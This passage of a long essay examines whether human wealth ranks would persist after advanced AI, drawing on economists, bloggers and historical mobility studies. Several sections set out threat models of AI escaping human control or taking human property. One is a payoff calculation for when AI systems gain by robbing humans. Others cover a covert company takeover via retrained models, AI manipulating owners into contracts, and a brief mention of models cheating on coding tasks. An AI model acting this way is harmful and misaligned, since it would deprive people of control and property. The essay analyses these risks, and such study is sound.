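The critic doubts that AI 2040's suggested reward for altruists would improve these incentives. He or she expects people who fear permanent inequality to accumulate wealth anyway, or to fake altruism. But warnings about a permanent underclass can also push people to accumulate wealth, as Laine found when readers took his essay as financial advice.

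## The view that no human class order would last

Some writers see little point in asking whether a permanent class of human owners would be tolerable, because they don't believe there could be one. They think the technology that makes workers unnecessary would soon make owners unnecessary too, or end property as we know it. Rosa's society would then be a passing phase. Owners could lose their place in several ways:

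| How owners lose their property | Does AI still obey people? | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| A government or faction takes it | Yes | The people who command the AI |
| AI takes it | No | AI |
| Owners lose it legally, through trade, bad investments or contracts they don't understand | On paper | AI, or institutions that AI runs |

### Workers, then owners, then governments

*No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* (June 2026), by the blogger Fernando Borretti, addresses people who hope to secure their future by buying shares in AI companies. Borretti assumes that AI can do all mental and physical work at least as well as people and more cheaply, and he argues that everything else follows from this assumption.

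Workers lose their jobs first. By 2036 or sooner, a typical company has a few human executives and a vast number of AI systems and robots. The executives' jobs are ceremonial because AI also manages the company. Companies still have customers because the government taxes what the machines produce and pays people welfare, which they spend on food and rent. Rosa lives in roughly this world.

Borretti pictures this society as a pyramid. The machines at the bottom do the work, and the state at the top keeps the peace and enforces property rights. Between them is a very thin layer of shareholders, whom neither the machines nor the state needs. The old aristocracy provided army officers, but machines can plan and fight wars. The shareholders own a legal claim to profits, which is worth something only while the state enforces it.

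He expects a war to expose the owners' weakness. In his scenario, the government wants their factories, they go to court, and the government arrests them and takes their shares. Generals and members of Congress now make up the board of the arms company Raytheon, and the AI that runs it keeps building missiles. Governments today have a good reason not to seize property, because people who expect confiscation stop working and investing. But obedient machines would work just as hard for a new owner, so this reason would not apply to them.

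On this view, governments are the last human institutions to lose power. Officials need sleep and can take in only a fraction of the information their AI systems use. A state under attack does better if its AI can respond without waiting for them, so the states that win are those that leave people out of more and more decisions. Eventually leaders only choose from a list of options written by AI, which can already predict what they will choose.

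This last stage depends on dangerous rivalry between states. If the great powers kept an agreement like the one in AI 2040, waiting for a human decision would be much less of a disadvantage. The argument for the stage before it has a different gap. Borretti explains why a government could do without shareholders, but it could also leave them alone, as several European countries have left royal families in their palaces long after taking away their power. He says his argument depends on whether the rich have much political power. He thinks they don't, but admits that he probably won't convince doubters in one post.

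Even a small risk of confiscation adds up, though. If the chance of it is p in any year:

chance of keeping a fortune for t years = (1 − p)^t

If an owner has a 1 percent risk of losing a fortune each year, the chance of keeping it is about even over 69 years and about 5 percent over 300. Ranks can therefore be permanent only if the yearly risk falls towards zero. Trammell and Patel think it might, because AI could lock in a more stable world without the shocks that used to wipe out fortunes.

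Confiscation also wouldn't abolish ranks. The generals and officials would become the new upper class, and Rosa would be below them instead of below the shareholders. Human ranks stop mattering only in Borretti's last stage, when nobody controls the government either.

### How a ruling class would hold on

Other sceptics doubt that the owners could keep such a society stable. Someone has to protect their property, put down revolts and keep the data centres running. If AI does these jobs, the owners' safety depends on whoever controls the AI. The obvious next step for a company or clique that pulled far ahead would be to shut down everyone else's AI development, which would take away the other capitalists' main source of wealth. A large fortune could then put its owner in danger, since insecure new rulers look for rivals who could pay for a revolt.

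Roman senators are a possible precedent. They reduced many free farmers to dependent tenants, but relied on soldiers from outside their class to maintain the order they profited from. Military leaders eventually replaced them as the ruling class in the western empire, though some senatorial families survived by adapting.

In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reaches a similar conclusion by considering whether voters still control the government. If they do when inequality becomes extreme, he expects them to tax or confiscate the largest fortunes. If they have lost control, whoever gained it will decide the future, and he expects that to be AI by default. He allows that a small group of people might keep control instead, and thinks most such groups would redistribute something and let inequality grow. That would be a lasting human class order, but most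 of today's shareholders would not be at the top.

In a comment on *On Owning Galaxies*, Scott Alexander argued that the head of an AI company would find it very hard to take over the world with a small group. He would have to replace the staff who shape the AI's behaviour with people who were both loyal and extremely competent, since a mistake could destroy the world he hoped to rule. They would need months to change every important model without anyone alerting the government. His company would also need a lead so large that all its rivals together couldn't stop him. One reader replied that Stalin had gained power largely by putting loyal people in key positions. Another thought the greater danger was a whole company turning its AI against the rest of the world, which would not require the chief executive to deceive his colleagues.

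### Losing a fortune legally

Owners might lose their position even if nobody broke the law. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, assumes a peaceful transition in which humans own everything at first. He compares these owners to the landed aristocracy, which had most of the capital and political power when the Industrial Revolution began but lost its dominance within a century or two, in many countries without violence.

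One reason is that the most valuable capital of the future doesn't exist yet. Buying a share of everything wouldn't solve this, because there are barriers to investing in young private firms, as Trammell and Patel describe, and some of these firms need little outside money.

Another reason is that owners can't capture everything AI produces. To do that, they would have to charge each AI system exactly as much as it could afford for the use of their capital. Medieval landlords came close with their tenants, because everybody knew roughly what a field would yield. Nobody knows what a new industry will yield, so an AI that trades on its own account will sometimes keep part of the gains and reinvest them. If a fixed fraction of human capital leaks away like this each time the economy doubles:

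human share after n doublings = (1 − leak)^n

With a leak of 10 percent, humans own 35 percent of all capital after ten doublings and 0.5 percent after fifty. Even so, after the first ten doublings they would be about 357 times as rich as at the start. Beren expects that almost everyone could live in great abundance while humanity's share shrinks towards zero.

This process lowers the position of humans as a group, but it doesn't have to change their ranks relative to one another. If all human fortunes shrink at the same rate, the owning families keep the same relative lead over one another and over Rosa.

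The leak also requires AI to be able to keep what it earns. If the law treats every AI as someone's property, whatever one owner fails to capture goes to another person. Beren therefore wants to prevent AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs, and he sees little direct commercial reason to build them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, discusses a legal form in which AI runs a corporation but a human owns it. The paper responds to the worry that this would speed up human disempowerment by pointing out that people would still vote and regulate AI. But people can lose control of wealth even if no AI legally owns anything. A philanthropist could set up a foundation to advance science, put AI in charge because people are less reliable, and have the AI reinvest the foundation's income forever. No person would receive the money or decide how to use it.

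Owners may lose control well before they lose ownership. Shareholders already know much less about a company than its managers do, and they would know even less if the managers were AI systems working in an industry that no human understood. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* compares people in this position to five-year-olds. A child has preferences, but parents can usually change them, often just by pointing out consequences. The law protects children partly because adults could easily exploit them, and adults might need similar protection from AI. Without it, as *On Owning Galaxies* warns, an advanced AI could surely find a legally binding way to get people to sign away everything they own. An owner could ask her own AI to check the contract, but her fortune would then depend on that AI's loyalty, which she couldn't judge.

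### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this worry from owners to everyone. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions can't function without people's work. People can easily underestimate how much this dependence matters because nobody has ever lived without it.

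A government that needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers has reasons to educate them and keep them fairly content, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI provides the revenue, runs the offices and staffs the army, those reasons disappear. The closest existing cases are states funded by oil, which need less from their citizens and can give them less attention.

This can happen without any AI rebelling, because firms and governments hand over decisions to AI when their competitors do. Each AI system may do exactly what its user asks while the combined result drifts away from what people want. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

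They also argue that repairing one institution can put more strain on another. Rosa's payment makes up for her lost wages, but it leaves her dependent on a state that no longer depends on taxes from people like her. The owning families need courts, even if they don't need welfare, and the law could become so complicated that only AI can follow it. Rosa's right to her payment and the owners' right to their dividends would then depend on the same institutions, which none of them could understand.

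How long human class ranks last depends on how far disempowerment goes. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich, but most economic activity comes to serve purposes unrelated to them. The old ranks could survive for a long time in the small part of the economy that still serves people. In absolute disempowerment, AI outbids people for land, energy and raw materials until they can't afford even necessities. Rosa would presumably reach that point long before the owning families did, so inequality among humans might matter most just before those families couldn't afford necessities either.

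The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out resistance. Its feedback loops only make things worse, but people who see a threat coming form movements, demand new policies and sometimes reverse a trend. Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipated this objection, since they expect companies that profit from replacing people to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Still, Jedlička is right that their argument establishes a risk, not an inevitable outcome. Resistance would not necessarily protect owners' position, however, because a conflict big enough to stop the spread of AI could easily threaten their fortunes too.

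Even a large loss of influence can be temporary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have also lost every realistic means of regaining their influence. People often delegate decisions, which is harmless as long as they can still change the rules or take back control of the decisions.

### Whether AI would respect human property

Zvi agrees with Trammell and Patel that inequality among owners would grow without limit if their assumptions held. He doubts the assumptions, several of which they left unstated. Their conclusion requires that humanity survives and that humans, not AI systems, remain the main owners of capital. It also requires that humans keep making sensible investment decisions although AI far surpasses them, and that someone enforces property rights indefinitely, even for a person who owns a galaxy.

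He quotes others who find this hard to believe. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought a legal title would mean nothing to a superintelligent AI. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, pointed out that property rights have not historically survived changes this large. Jan Kulveit described faith in shares as the next stage of denial for people who have accepted that their labour will lose its value. The technology analyst Ben Thompson thought it odd that AI this capable would still follow the property law of 2025.

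These arguments are mostly about power and are strongest if a single AI, or a closely united group of AIs, can overpower everyone else. If many AI systems had similar strength, each would have something to lose from lawlessness. *On Owning Galaxies* accepts this but finds no reason for the AIs to include humans in whatever system they set up among themselves.

In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson suggested choosing future robots much as a person would choose a country to retire in. Retirees have little to sell, so they need neighbours who won't rob them, and those neighbours' values matter much less. If robots keep the peace with humans under the same law they use among themselves, humanity's "retirement income" should buy it a comfortable, if not central, place.

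Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, explains why property law might continue to protect humans. Alaska has about $1 trillion of wealth, not counting federal property, and the other 49 American states could change the constitution and take it. They don't, in large part because every state, and everyone with property, would then wonder who was next. AI systems that owned property would have the same reason not to rob humans, even when human work had become worthless. Salib and Goldstein (2026) also want AI to have the right to make contracts, hold property and sue. They argue that under present law, humans and AI systems would each do best by disempowering the other, although the conflict would greatly harm both.

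Assadi's argument can be put as a simple calculation. Suppose humans own a fraction h of all property. The AI systems take it and divide it in proportion to what each already has, and each of them then runs a risk q of being the next victim and losing everything. The theft pays, on average, if

(1 − q) / (1 − h) > 1

which is true whenever q is smaller than h. If humans own 20 percent of everything, AI systems need to fear a risk of at least 20 percent before they leave humans alone. If humans own 1 percent, a risk of 1 percent is enough. The slow legal loss that Beren describes could therefore help protect what people have left, by making them less worth robbing.

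The weak point is q. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, which works out Hanson's idea in more detail, warns against any obvious line where the law could stop applying. If that line separates humans from AI systems, the AI systems can treat robbing humans as a special case that threatens none of them, and q falls almost to zero. A society with many kinds of robots and many mixtures of human and machine would be safer, as long as one law covered them all. Assadi adds that the argument fails if one AI outgrows all the others, because it would have nobody to fear. In January 2026 he put the chance of a software intelligence explosion, which could produce such an AI, at 5 to 10 percent. His conclusion would be much weaker if the chance were much higher.

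However, Zvi points out that if AI systems may own property, they will end up with all the capital even without stealing any, because they will be better investors. Hanson's solution therefore protects humans from theft but exposes them to losing their capital legally. It would still preserve ranks among humans, who would be like rich and poor retirees in a country that others run.

### Machines that enforce the law, and machines that level

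AI that does what people intend could make property safer than ever. Human police take bribes, judges make mistakes and soldiers change sides. The nightwatchmen that Forethought wants to put on space probes are meant to have none of these weaknesses. In his comment on *On Owning Galaxies*, Alexander expected that if alignment succeeds, AI will follow a written specification much as a good remote worker follows instructions, serving its users, obeying national law and deferring to some kind of corporate board. Critics answered that AI models still cheated on programming tasks, and that companies had written these specifications for chatbots, not for superintelligence.

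Obedient AI alone would not protect the owners. The AI that runs Raytheon in Borretti's story is perfectly obedient, so the government can replace the shareholders without losing a day's production. Owners need AI that would refuse to carry out an illegal seizure and a government that can't make the seizure legal.

An AI might also end stratification against its owners' wishes because it was aligned with humanity's interests. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that such an AI would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it arrived. Everyone could then end up with equal wealth. Alexander thought this possible but unlikely, since this kind of alignment is very hard to achieve, mainstream alignment research isn't working on it, and companies have no reason to switch to it.

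If Trammell is right about saving, redistributing wealth once would not keep people equal, because patient people would become richer than others again. The AI would have to keep redistributing or restrict what people could sell. Everyone would then be equal under a power they could not resist. Borretti calls such a life a cage, even if it is too big for anyone to see the bars. This arrangement would also fail Anderson's test, because everyone, including the former owners, would live at the mercy of another's will.

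### What lasting human ranks would need

The order that Laine and Trammell describe can last only if AI stays obedient to people and does not build up wealth for its own purposes. It also requires that no government, company or clique become strong enough to take everyone else's property, and that the law keep binding those who could get away with breaking it.

*Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* warns that a forecast quickly becomes less likely as it depends on more such conditions. A forecast that needs ten assumptions, each 60 percent likely, has only a 0.6 percent chance of coming true. With three such assumptions, the chance is about 22 percent. But these figures treat the assumptions as independent, which they are not here. AI that refuses to break the law also makes a coup much harder, while AI that obeys whoever holds the password makes one easier, so the conditions may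 well hold together or fail together.

If AI escapes human control altogether, ranks among humans last only as long as AI tolerates them. But if a faction seizes everything and its AI stays obedient, today's owners lose their place to a harsher human order, with one small group above everyone else. Unlike earlier dictators, this group would not need soldiers who might refuse an order. The sceptics therefore have a better case that present fortunes are insecure than that human ranks will disappear.

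## The view that work and status will keep society open

The technology analyst Ben Thompson doubts the assumption, shared by most of the views so far, that people without capital will have nothing left to sell. In *AI and the Human Condition*, his January 2026 Stratechery reply to Trammell and Patel, he argued that people want things from other people and will keep paying for them even if robots can do every job. If he is right, Rosa could earn her own living, and her grandchildren could rise much as people do now.

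Part of his argument is historical. The share of Americans working in agriculture fell from 81 percent in 1810 to 1 percent two centuries later. Food became cheap, and people moved into far better-paid factory and office jobs that nobody could have described in advance. Thompson's own job, making podcasts, didn't exist thirty years ago.

People who lose their work to machines don't always find new work that is as good, though. American telephone companies replaced their operators with machines between about 1920 and 1940. Imas told Patel that the operators found other jobs, but at lower pay and often with too little to do. Former farm workers, like the workers Myrdal worried about, found new work because there were jobs that machines couldn't yet do.

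Thompson's argument therefore depends mostly on what people like. He is sure that most people will prefer human sexual partners to robots, and he expects courtship to support an economy of its own, because perfect goods that anyone can get from a robot won't impress a lover. He also thinks AI art will make human art more valuable. He encourages his daughter to pursue art, though he admits in a footnote that he is working hard to build up capital for her.

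He even hopes that beautiful buildings will return. Medieval builders could spend thousands of person-years on a cathedral because labour was cheap, and such projects became too expensive once workers were more productive. But if people carve stone again because their wages have collapsed, they have work without a chance to move up, so the example counts against him on social mobility.

Thompson also accuses Trammell and Patel of inconsistency. They worry that people with everything they need will still mind that others have more. If people still feel envy amid abundance, he argues, they should also still want human company and human-made things. That seems right, but a job exists only if someone pays for it, whereas people can feel envy without spending anything. His argument is a good reason to expect some demand for human work, but it doesn't show how much.

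### How spending could shift towards people

Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector, meaning goods and services that people value partly because a human is involved. A doctor's work belongs to it if patients would pay extra to hear a diagnosis from a person, even if machines did all the tests and paperwork. The work of teachers, nurses, therapists, clergy and waiters might also belong to it.

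Imas opens *What will be scarce?* with the example of Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making and cut staff, then decided this had been a mistake and hired more baristas per café. One company's change of plan is weak evidence about the whole economy, and baristas earn little, but the example shows that people sometimes pay for service a machine could replace.

The economic mechanism is the same one that moved workers off farms. People can only eat so much, so as they get richer they spend a smaller share of their income on food and a larger share on other things. Suppose they spend a fifth of their income on services provided by humans, and this spending grows by 1.5 percent whenever their income grows by 1 percent. When they are ten times as rich, they will spend 63 percent of their income on these services. The number of hours humans work will have hardly changed, so most of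 the extra money will go into higher wages.

Imas relies on a 2021 study by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, which attributes over 75 percent of past shifts between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changing prices. In 2022, the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the gap was much larger for restaurants, entertainment and education.

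Trammell thinks these comparisons leave out goods that don't exist yet. He asked Patel to imagine a Mongolian economist centuries ago trying to predict what people would buy once machines made everything cheap. The economist might have reasoned that people would soon have all the horses, yogurt and yurts they wanted and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, inventors came up with cars, antibiotics and computers, and the share of spending that went to singers stayed tiny. If AI invents new products quickly enough, people may keep finding machine-made things they would rather buy.

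Imas answered that performers are the wrong comparison, because the relational sector also includes much of medicine, education and care. These industries are large, but people have had to hire humans for this work because no machine could do it. The size of the industries therefore doesn't show how much customers would pay for the human part alone. Imas says the data to measure this don't exist yet, and he wants researchers to collect them by asking people what they would pay for the same service as its tasks are automated one by one.

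### How much would support a middle class

Workers in the relational sector can earn money from one another, but some of it leaks away whenever they buy something made by machines. Owners have to replace what leaks. If workers spend a fraction h of their income on other people's work, and owners spend a fraction k of theirs, then:

wages = h × wages + k × income from capital

wages as a share of all income = k / (1 − h + k)

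| Share of workers' income spent on human work (h) | Share of owners' income spent on human work (k) | Wages as a share of all income |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 4% |
| 50% | 10% | 17% |
| 80% | 10% | 33% |
| 80% | 30% | 60% |

The last row matches today's wage share. Only the part of each bill that pays for human work counts. If a clinic charges $100 and $20 of that pays the doctor, only the $20 counts.

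Suppose a middle-class income is at least half the average. If nearly everyone works for the same wage and owns nothing, wages must make up about half of all income for workers to be middle class. In a much richer economy, workers could live comfortably on a far smaller share, but they would rank well below the owners. An hour's wage would also buy only about an hour of someone else's work, while an owner could hire a household staff of tutors and nurses.

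The fraction k may be low even if owners love human service, because the income they reinvest counts in its denominator. Patel pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg hires martial-arts instructors and dancers but keeps most of his wealth in Meta shares. If the most persistent savers end up with most of the capital, as Trammell expects, k falls over time. Taxing owners and giving the money to people who spend a larger share of it on one another's services would raise k again.

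Imas accepts that the wage share may fall as automation spreads but expects it to remain substantial. How wages are divided among workers also matters. A few podcasters can take most of the money because each can entertain millions of people. Care work could support a broad middle class but would make few people rich, since a nurse can look after only a few patients at a time.

### Comparative advantage

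Another argument for human work doesn't require anyone to prefer humans. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, introduce it by comparing people after AGI to ants. Even a far superior being might gain from trading with ants, because its own time has other uses. Economists call the underlying principle comparative advantage. Suppose a machine is better than Rosa at both writing reports and cooking:

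| | Reports per hour | Meals per hour | Reports given up to cook one meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Rosa | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

Each meal Rosa cooks frees the machine to write two more reports. If she trades each meal for 1.5 reports, an hour's cooking gets her three reports instead of the one she could have written. The machine's owner gives up three reports for two meals, instead of the four the machine could have written in the time it takes to cook them. Both gain, and they would still gain if the machine were a million times faster at both tasks.

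But the gain can be tiny. An hour of Rosa's cooking saves the machine 2.4 minutes. If machine time costs $10 an hour, nobody will pay her more than 40 cents an hour. That still buys two machine-cooked meals, but it may not cover her rent if a data centre would pay more for the land under her flat.

The trade can also fail altogether. If the machine needs three minutes to check Rosa's cooking, hiring her wastes its time. Patel expects this problem to grow as companies organise their work around AI systems that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in ways people can't follow. Trammell added that having a person do one step of a job might make the whole job slower or its result worse.

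### Restrepo's limit on wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, turns this limit on Rosa's pay into a general result. He assumes that enough computing power can do any kind of work, including physical work through machines, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. People and computers then become interchangeable sources of output. When computers do some of every kind of work:

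output = A × (Q + H)

wage = A × computing power needed to replace the worker

wages as a share of income = H / (Q + H)

Suppose it would take 100 units of computing power to replace all human workers, and total computing power grows from 100 units to 9,900. Output rises 50-fold, but total wages don't change, so their share of income falls from 50 percent to 1 percent. Restrepo's main result is that this share eventually approaches zero.

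He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and that all computers together might one day perform 10^54. On those figures, wages would eventually fall below a trillionth of a trillionth of income. But he puts current computing capacity at only about 10^21, far less than all human brains combined, so wages' share could take a long time to fall that far. It would fall sooner if AI needed less computing power than a brain to do the same job.

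Restrepo also finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If they were lower, workers could do better by setting up a zone without AI and producing what they used to produce. He assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. The zone would also need land and energy, and might have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo replies that wages and rents together would still rise, but that would not help Rosa, who owns no land. Even where his result holds, it applies to total wages, so some workers could lose a great deal.

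If wages stay the same while the economy grows, it also becomes harder for workers to move up by saving. Once the economy has grown 100-fold, a year's savings buy roughly a hundredth of the share of the world's capital they bought before.

Some work might stay entirely human. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, is work without which growth would eventually stall. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or live performance, can stay at the same level while everything else grows. In his account, computers eventually take over all the bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary work, but only because they do it for less than the computing power would cost.

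Restrepo and Thompson disagree about whether a better machine can make up for not being human. Restrepo imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never gets tired and matches the best therapists in the world. He doubts that many people would insist on a human instead, or refuse to let a superhuman doctor treat their sick child because it lacked a human touch. Imas suggested to Patel that evolution might preserve the preference for people, since those who are happy with machines may be less likely to find a mate and have children.

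The answer probably differs from job to job. Parents want the doctor who is most likely to cure their child, but a mourner may want a friend at a funeral, however well a robot could comfort her. In jobs where customers won't accept a machine, Restrepo's limit no longer applies, and wages can rise with what rich customers are willing to pay.

### When value moves to a new bottleneck

Old fortunes might also shrink if value keeps moving to the next scarce resource, as one of Laine's readers predicted. Patel noted, for example, that the number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold while the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen. But he also noted that Nvidia's H100, a chip for running AI, cost more to rent in June 2026 than three years earlier, because better AI had made more valuable uses possible.

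This helps people without capital only if they have the next scarce thing. One candidate is human judgement. Christian Catalini found that AI can produce complex work for almost nothing, while the time a person needs to check it stays the same (described in MIT Sloan 2026). Good checkers could therefore become very valuable. But people usually learn this skill by doing junior work, which AI is taking over, although AI may also train them faster. The advantage lasts only until machines can check work as well as people.

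If the next scarce thing is land or a mineral, existing owners can buy it. Patel thinks one reason the Rockefellers' descendants don't own everything is that investors a century ago had no easy way to buy a share of the whole economy, and those who missed a few successful companies fell behind. Someone who owns a little of everything profits no matter what becomes scarce next.

### Contests for places at the top

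A society can't give everyone the best view in town, a seat in parliament, first prize in a competition or a house on the quietest beach, however rich it becomes. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch called such things positional goods, meaning goods whose value to one person depends on how few others have them.

Some human-made goods are partly positional, which means that buyers are partly paying for other people to go without. In experiments by Imas and Kristóf Madarász, people offered about twice as much for a product when they learned that others, chosen at random, would be unable to get it. The participants were anonymous, so they weren't trying to impress anyone. Rarity also favours human artists. In another experiment, human-made art prints gained 44 percent in value when there was only one copy, while AI-made prints gained 21 percent.

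Competing for status would keep people busy and could give Rosa's grandchildren something to strive for. In *At least you're likable*, Willemyns contrasts a world where everyone competes in a single ranking, as in the television episode "Nosedive", with one where separate fields have their own heroes. Separate fields let more people reach the top. A granddaughter with no status among the owners could be the most respected gardener or chess player in her region.

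If rank can consist of standing as well as wealth and power, she has risen. But someone else had to come second, so contests like these can change who ranks where without making society better off overall. They can also leave differences in wealth and power unchanged. The composer Joseph Haydn became famous across Europe while working for the Esterházy princes, who required him by contract to wear livery and could still dismiss him. Winning an office with the power to tax the owners is different, because it gives the winner some control over their wealth.

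Owners would also have an advantage in many of these contests. If human attention is scarce, the best teachers and coaches will be expensive, and the owners' children will get more of their time.

### What today's labour market shows

Work has recently led some people into the owning class. In 1941 the political theorist James Burnham predicted that managers would replace capitalists. In *The End Of Upward Mobility*, Milanović and Gilman (2026) argue that managers became capitalists instead. They use "homoploutia" to mean being rich from both work and capital, which they define as being in the top tenth by wages, by capital income and by total income. About 3 percent of Americans qualify, a share that has risen steadily since the early 1980s. In Mexico, where the rich mostly don't work for wages, the share is below 1 percent.

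These families are unusually well protected because, as Milanović and Gilman explain, a salary covers a bad year on the stock market and investments cover the loss of a job. If AI took away their salaries, they would still receive an average of more than $80,000 a year per household from capital, while about 60 percent of American households receive almost nothing from it. In an earlier essay, *El nuevo mundo distópico-utópico de la Inteligencia Artificial*, Milanovic (2026) imagined AI ending the middle class and leaving four classes, from a lumpenproletariat to "technolords".

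The 3 percent figure includes these families regardless of how they got there. Some will have bought shares with their salaries, while others will have had rich parents pay for the education that led to the salary. Mobility between generations has also fallen as the group has grown, which would be unlikely if wages were opening the owning class to everyone.

Upward mobility was weakening before AI could have had much effect. According to The Straits Times' *Income growth alone won't sustain social mobility in Singapore* (2026), the economist Raj Chetty and his colleagues found that about 90 percent of Americans born in 1940 earned more than their parents, but only about half of those born in the 1980s did. In *Class Mobility in the Era of Rising Inequality* (2026), Wodtke, Wang and colleagues found that movement between occupational classes stayed roughly stable overall for Americans born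 between 1945 and 1990, but declined among people from the upper and lower classes. UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's policy school, reports that the shift from factory work to professional and service jobs, which used to move people up, has slowed. Thompson expects that shift to continue.

AI has so far often helped people with less skill, experience or education. In *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, the economist and politician Andrew Leigh (2026) describes a study of more than 5,000 customer-support workers. An AI assistant raised productivity by 15 percent overall, and by about 30 percent among the less skilled and less experienced. Workers with two months' experience who used the assistant did about as well as those with over six months' experience who didn't. In a randomised experiment with nearly 1,200 adults, AI closed about three quarters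 of the gap between more and less educated people on a business task.

These results concern AI used as a tool. If AI helps novices perform as well as experts, wages may become more equal as long as people still do the job. If AI can later do the job alone, both novices and experts lose their wages.

American employment figures showed little damage by mid-2026. Imas told Patel in June that the share of prime-age Americans in work was the highest since its peak in 2000, and that analysts at Yale's Budget Lab had found barely any effect of AI on jobs. Hiring of junior software developers had fallen slightly below its earlier trend. Leigh finds the evidence on young workers mixed. American payroll data show tentative signs of slower hiring in jobs exposed to AI, but some researchers attribute this to working from home, and in Denmark the companies that adopted chatbots did not drive the decline.

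The figures are good evidence against the claim that AI had already removed the ladder by then, but they can't rule out a sudden fall later. In Restrepo's model, people whose work computers can't yet do may earn unusually high wages because everything else depends on their skills. Their wages could be at their highest in the year before an AI breakthrough automates the last task they can do. Their pay then drops at once to the cost of the computing power that replaces them.

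## What history shows about wealth surviving upheaval

Laine and Trammell expect a family's rank at the transition to predict its rank long afterwards, while Borretti expects upheaval to destroy the existing hierarchy. Rich families have faced wars, revolutions and confiscations before, and for some of these events, the records are good enough to show whose descendants ended up at the top of society.

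### How fast an advantage fades

Small differences in the intergenerational elasticity, the share of its advantage that a family keeps each generation, add up:

| Share of advantage kept each generation | Left after 3 generations | After 10 | After 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% | 0.0002% |
| 85% | 61% | 20% | 4.6% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 38% |

Suppose a family has twice the typical income. Economists measure this kind of advantage in logarithms. If the family keeps 50 percent of its advantage each generation on that measure, its great-grandchildren can expect about 9 percent more than the typical income. If it keeps 95 percent, they can expect 81 percent more.

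Studies that compare parents with their children usually find an elasticity of around 0.5 or less in rich countries. If that rate held in every generation, a family's origins would hardly matter after a century.

### Six centuries in Florence

In 1427, the government of Florence carried out a tax survey of about 10,000 families. Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, compared it with the city's tax records for 2011. Nobody can trace that many family trees over six centuries, so they used surnames. They estimated what people with each surname earned in 1427, then checked whether people with the higher-earning surnames also earned more in 2011. They could match about 800 surnames, which belonged to 52,000 taxpayers in 2011.

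The elasticity of earnings between 1427 and 2011 was about 0.04. People whose ancestors were at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 could expect to earn about 5 percent more in 2011 than people whose ancestors were at the 10th. For wealth, the difference was 12 percent. Barone and Mocetti shuffled the modern surnames at random a million times, and fewer than 1 percent of the shuffles produced a link as strong as the real one.

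The period covers about 19 generations. If the elasticity had been 0.5 throughout, the families' original advantage should no longer be detectable, so they must have kept far more of it for most of that time. Barone and Mocetti calculate that if the elasticity fell to 0.5 during the 20th century, it must have been slightly above 0.9 before then. They tentatively attribute the later increase in mobility to industry, mass schooling and the welfare state.

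Still, 12 percent is far smaller than the gap between rich and poor in 1427. Even at an elasticity of 0.9, a family loses half its advantage in about 200 years. Family ranks in Florence did fade, but the city is evidence that this can happen very slowly.

The estimate also has limits. More than half of the surnames from 1427 don't appear in the matched records. If the missing families had kept none of their advantage, the elasticity of earnings would fall to about 0.016. The 2011 wealth figures are estimated from real estate income, so they leave out shares, the kind of wealth that matters most in the AI debate. Barone and Mocetti also note that no revolution overturned the city's whole social order in those centuries.

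### Clark's surnames

The economic historian Gregory Clark thinks the persistence of social status is still high today. In *The Son Also Rises* (2014), he looked for rare surnames that were unusually common in an elite, such as students at Oxford and Cambridge, and measured how quickly that overrepresentation faded. By his count, at least 58 people called Pepys have enrolled at the two universities since 1496. A typical surname shared by as many people would have produced two or three. He concluded that families keep roughly 80 percent of their status in each generation, and that this has changed little over the centuries.

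Clark's explanation for the lower figures in other studies is that income is a poor measure of a family's underlying status. A banker's daughter who becomes a badly paid historian earns much less than her father, but her children may do as well as he did. In symbols:

correlation of incomes after m generations = s × h^m

Here h is the share of underlying status that parents pass on, and s describes how closely income follows status. If h is 0.8 and s is 0.6, the correlation between parents and children is 0.48. The formula gives a correlation of 0.38 between grandparents and grandchildren, higher than the 0.23 obtained by squaring the parent-child correlation.

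Raj Chetty and his colleagues objected that distinctive surnames often belong to particular ethnic or racial groups. If employers discriminate against a group, its members may rise and fall a lot relative to one another while the group's average hardly moves. Clark's method would measure that average and miss the movement of individual families. Barone and Mocetti add that Clark chose surnames from the top and bottom of society, and that later studies did not support some of his predictions.

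Barone and Mocetti's data include surnames of every rank from a single city, which reduces this problem. Their Florentine result would fit Clark's formula if h were between 0.8 and 0.9. But it would also fit a society that used to be much more rigid, or one where grandparents influence their grandchildren directly, and Barone and Mocetti can't tell which explanation is right.

### When governments took the money away

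Confiscation helps researchers separate the effect of money from the effects of everything else that rich families pass on. After losing the money, descendants should climb back if skills, habits or connections keep these families on top, but not if money does.

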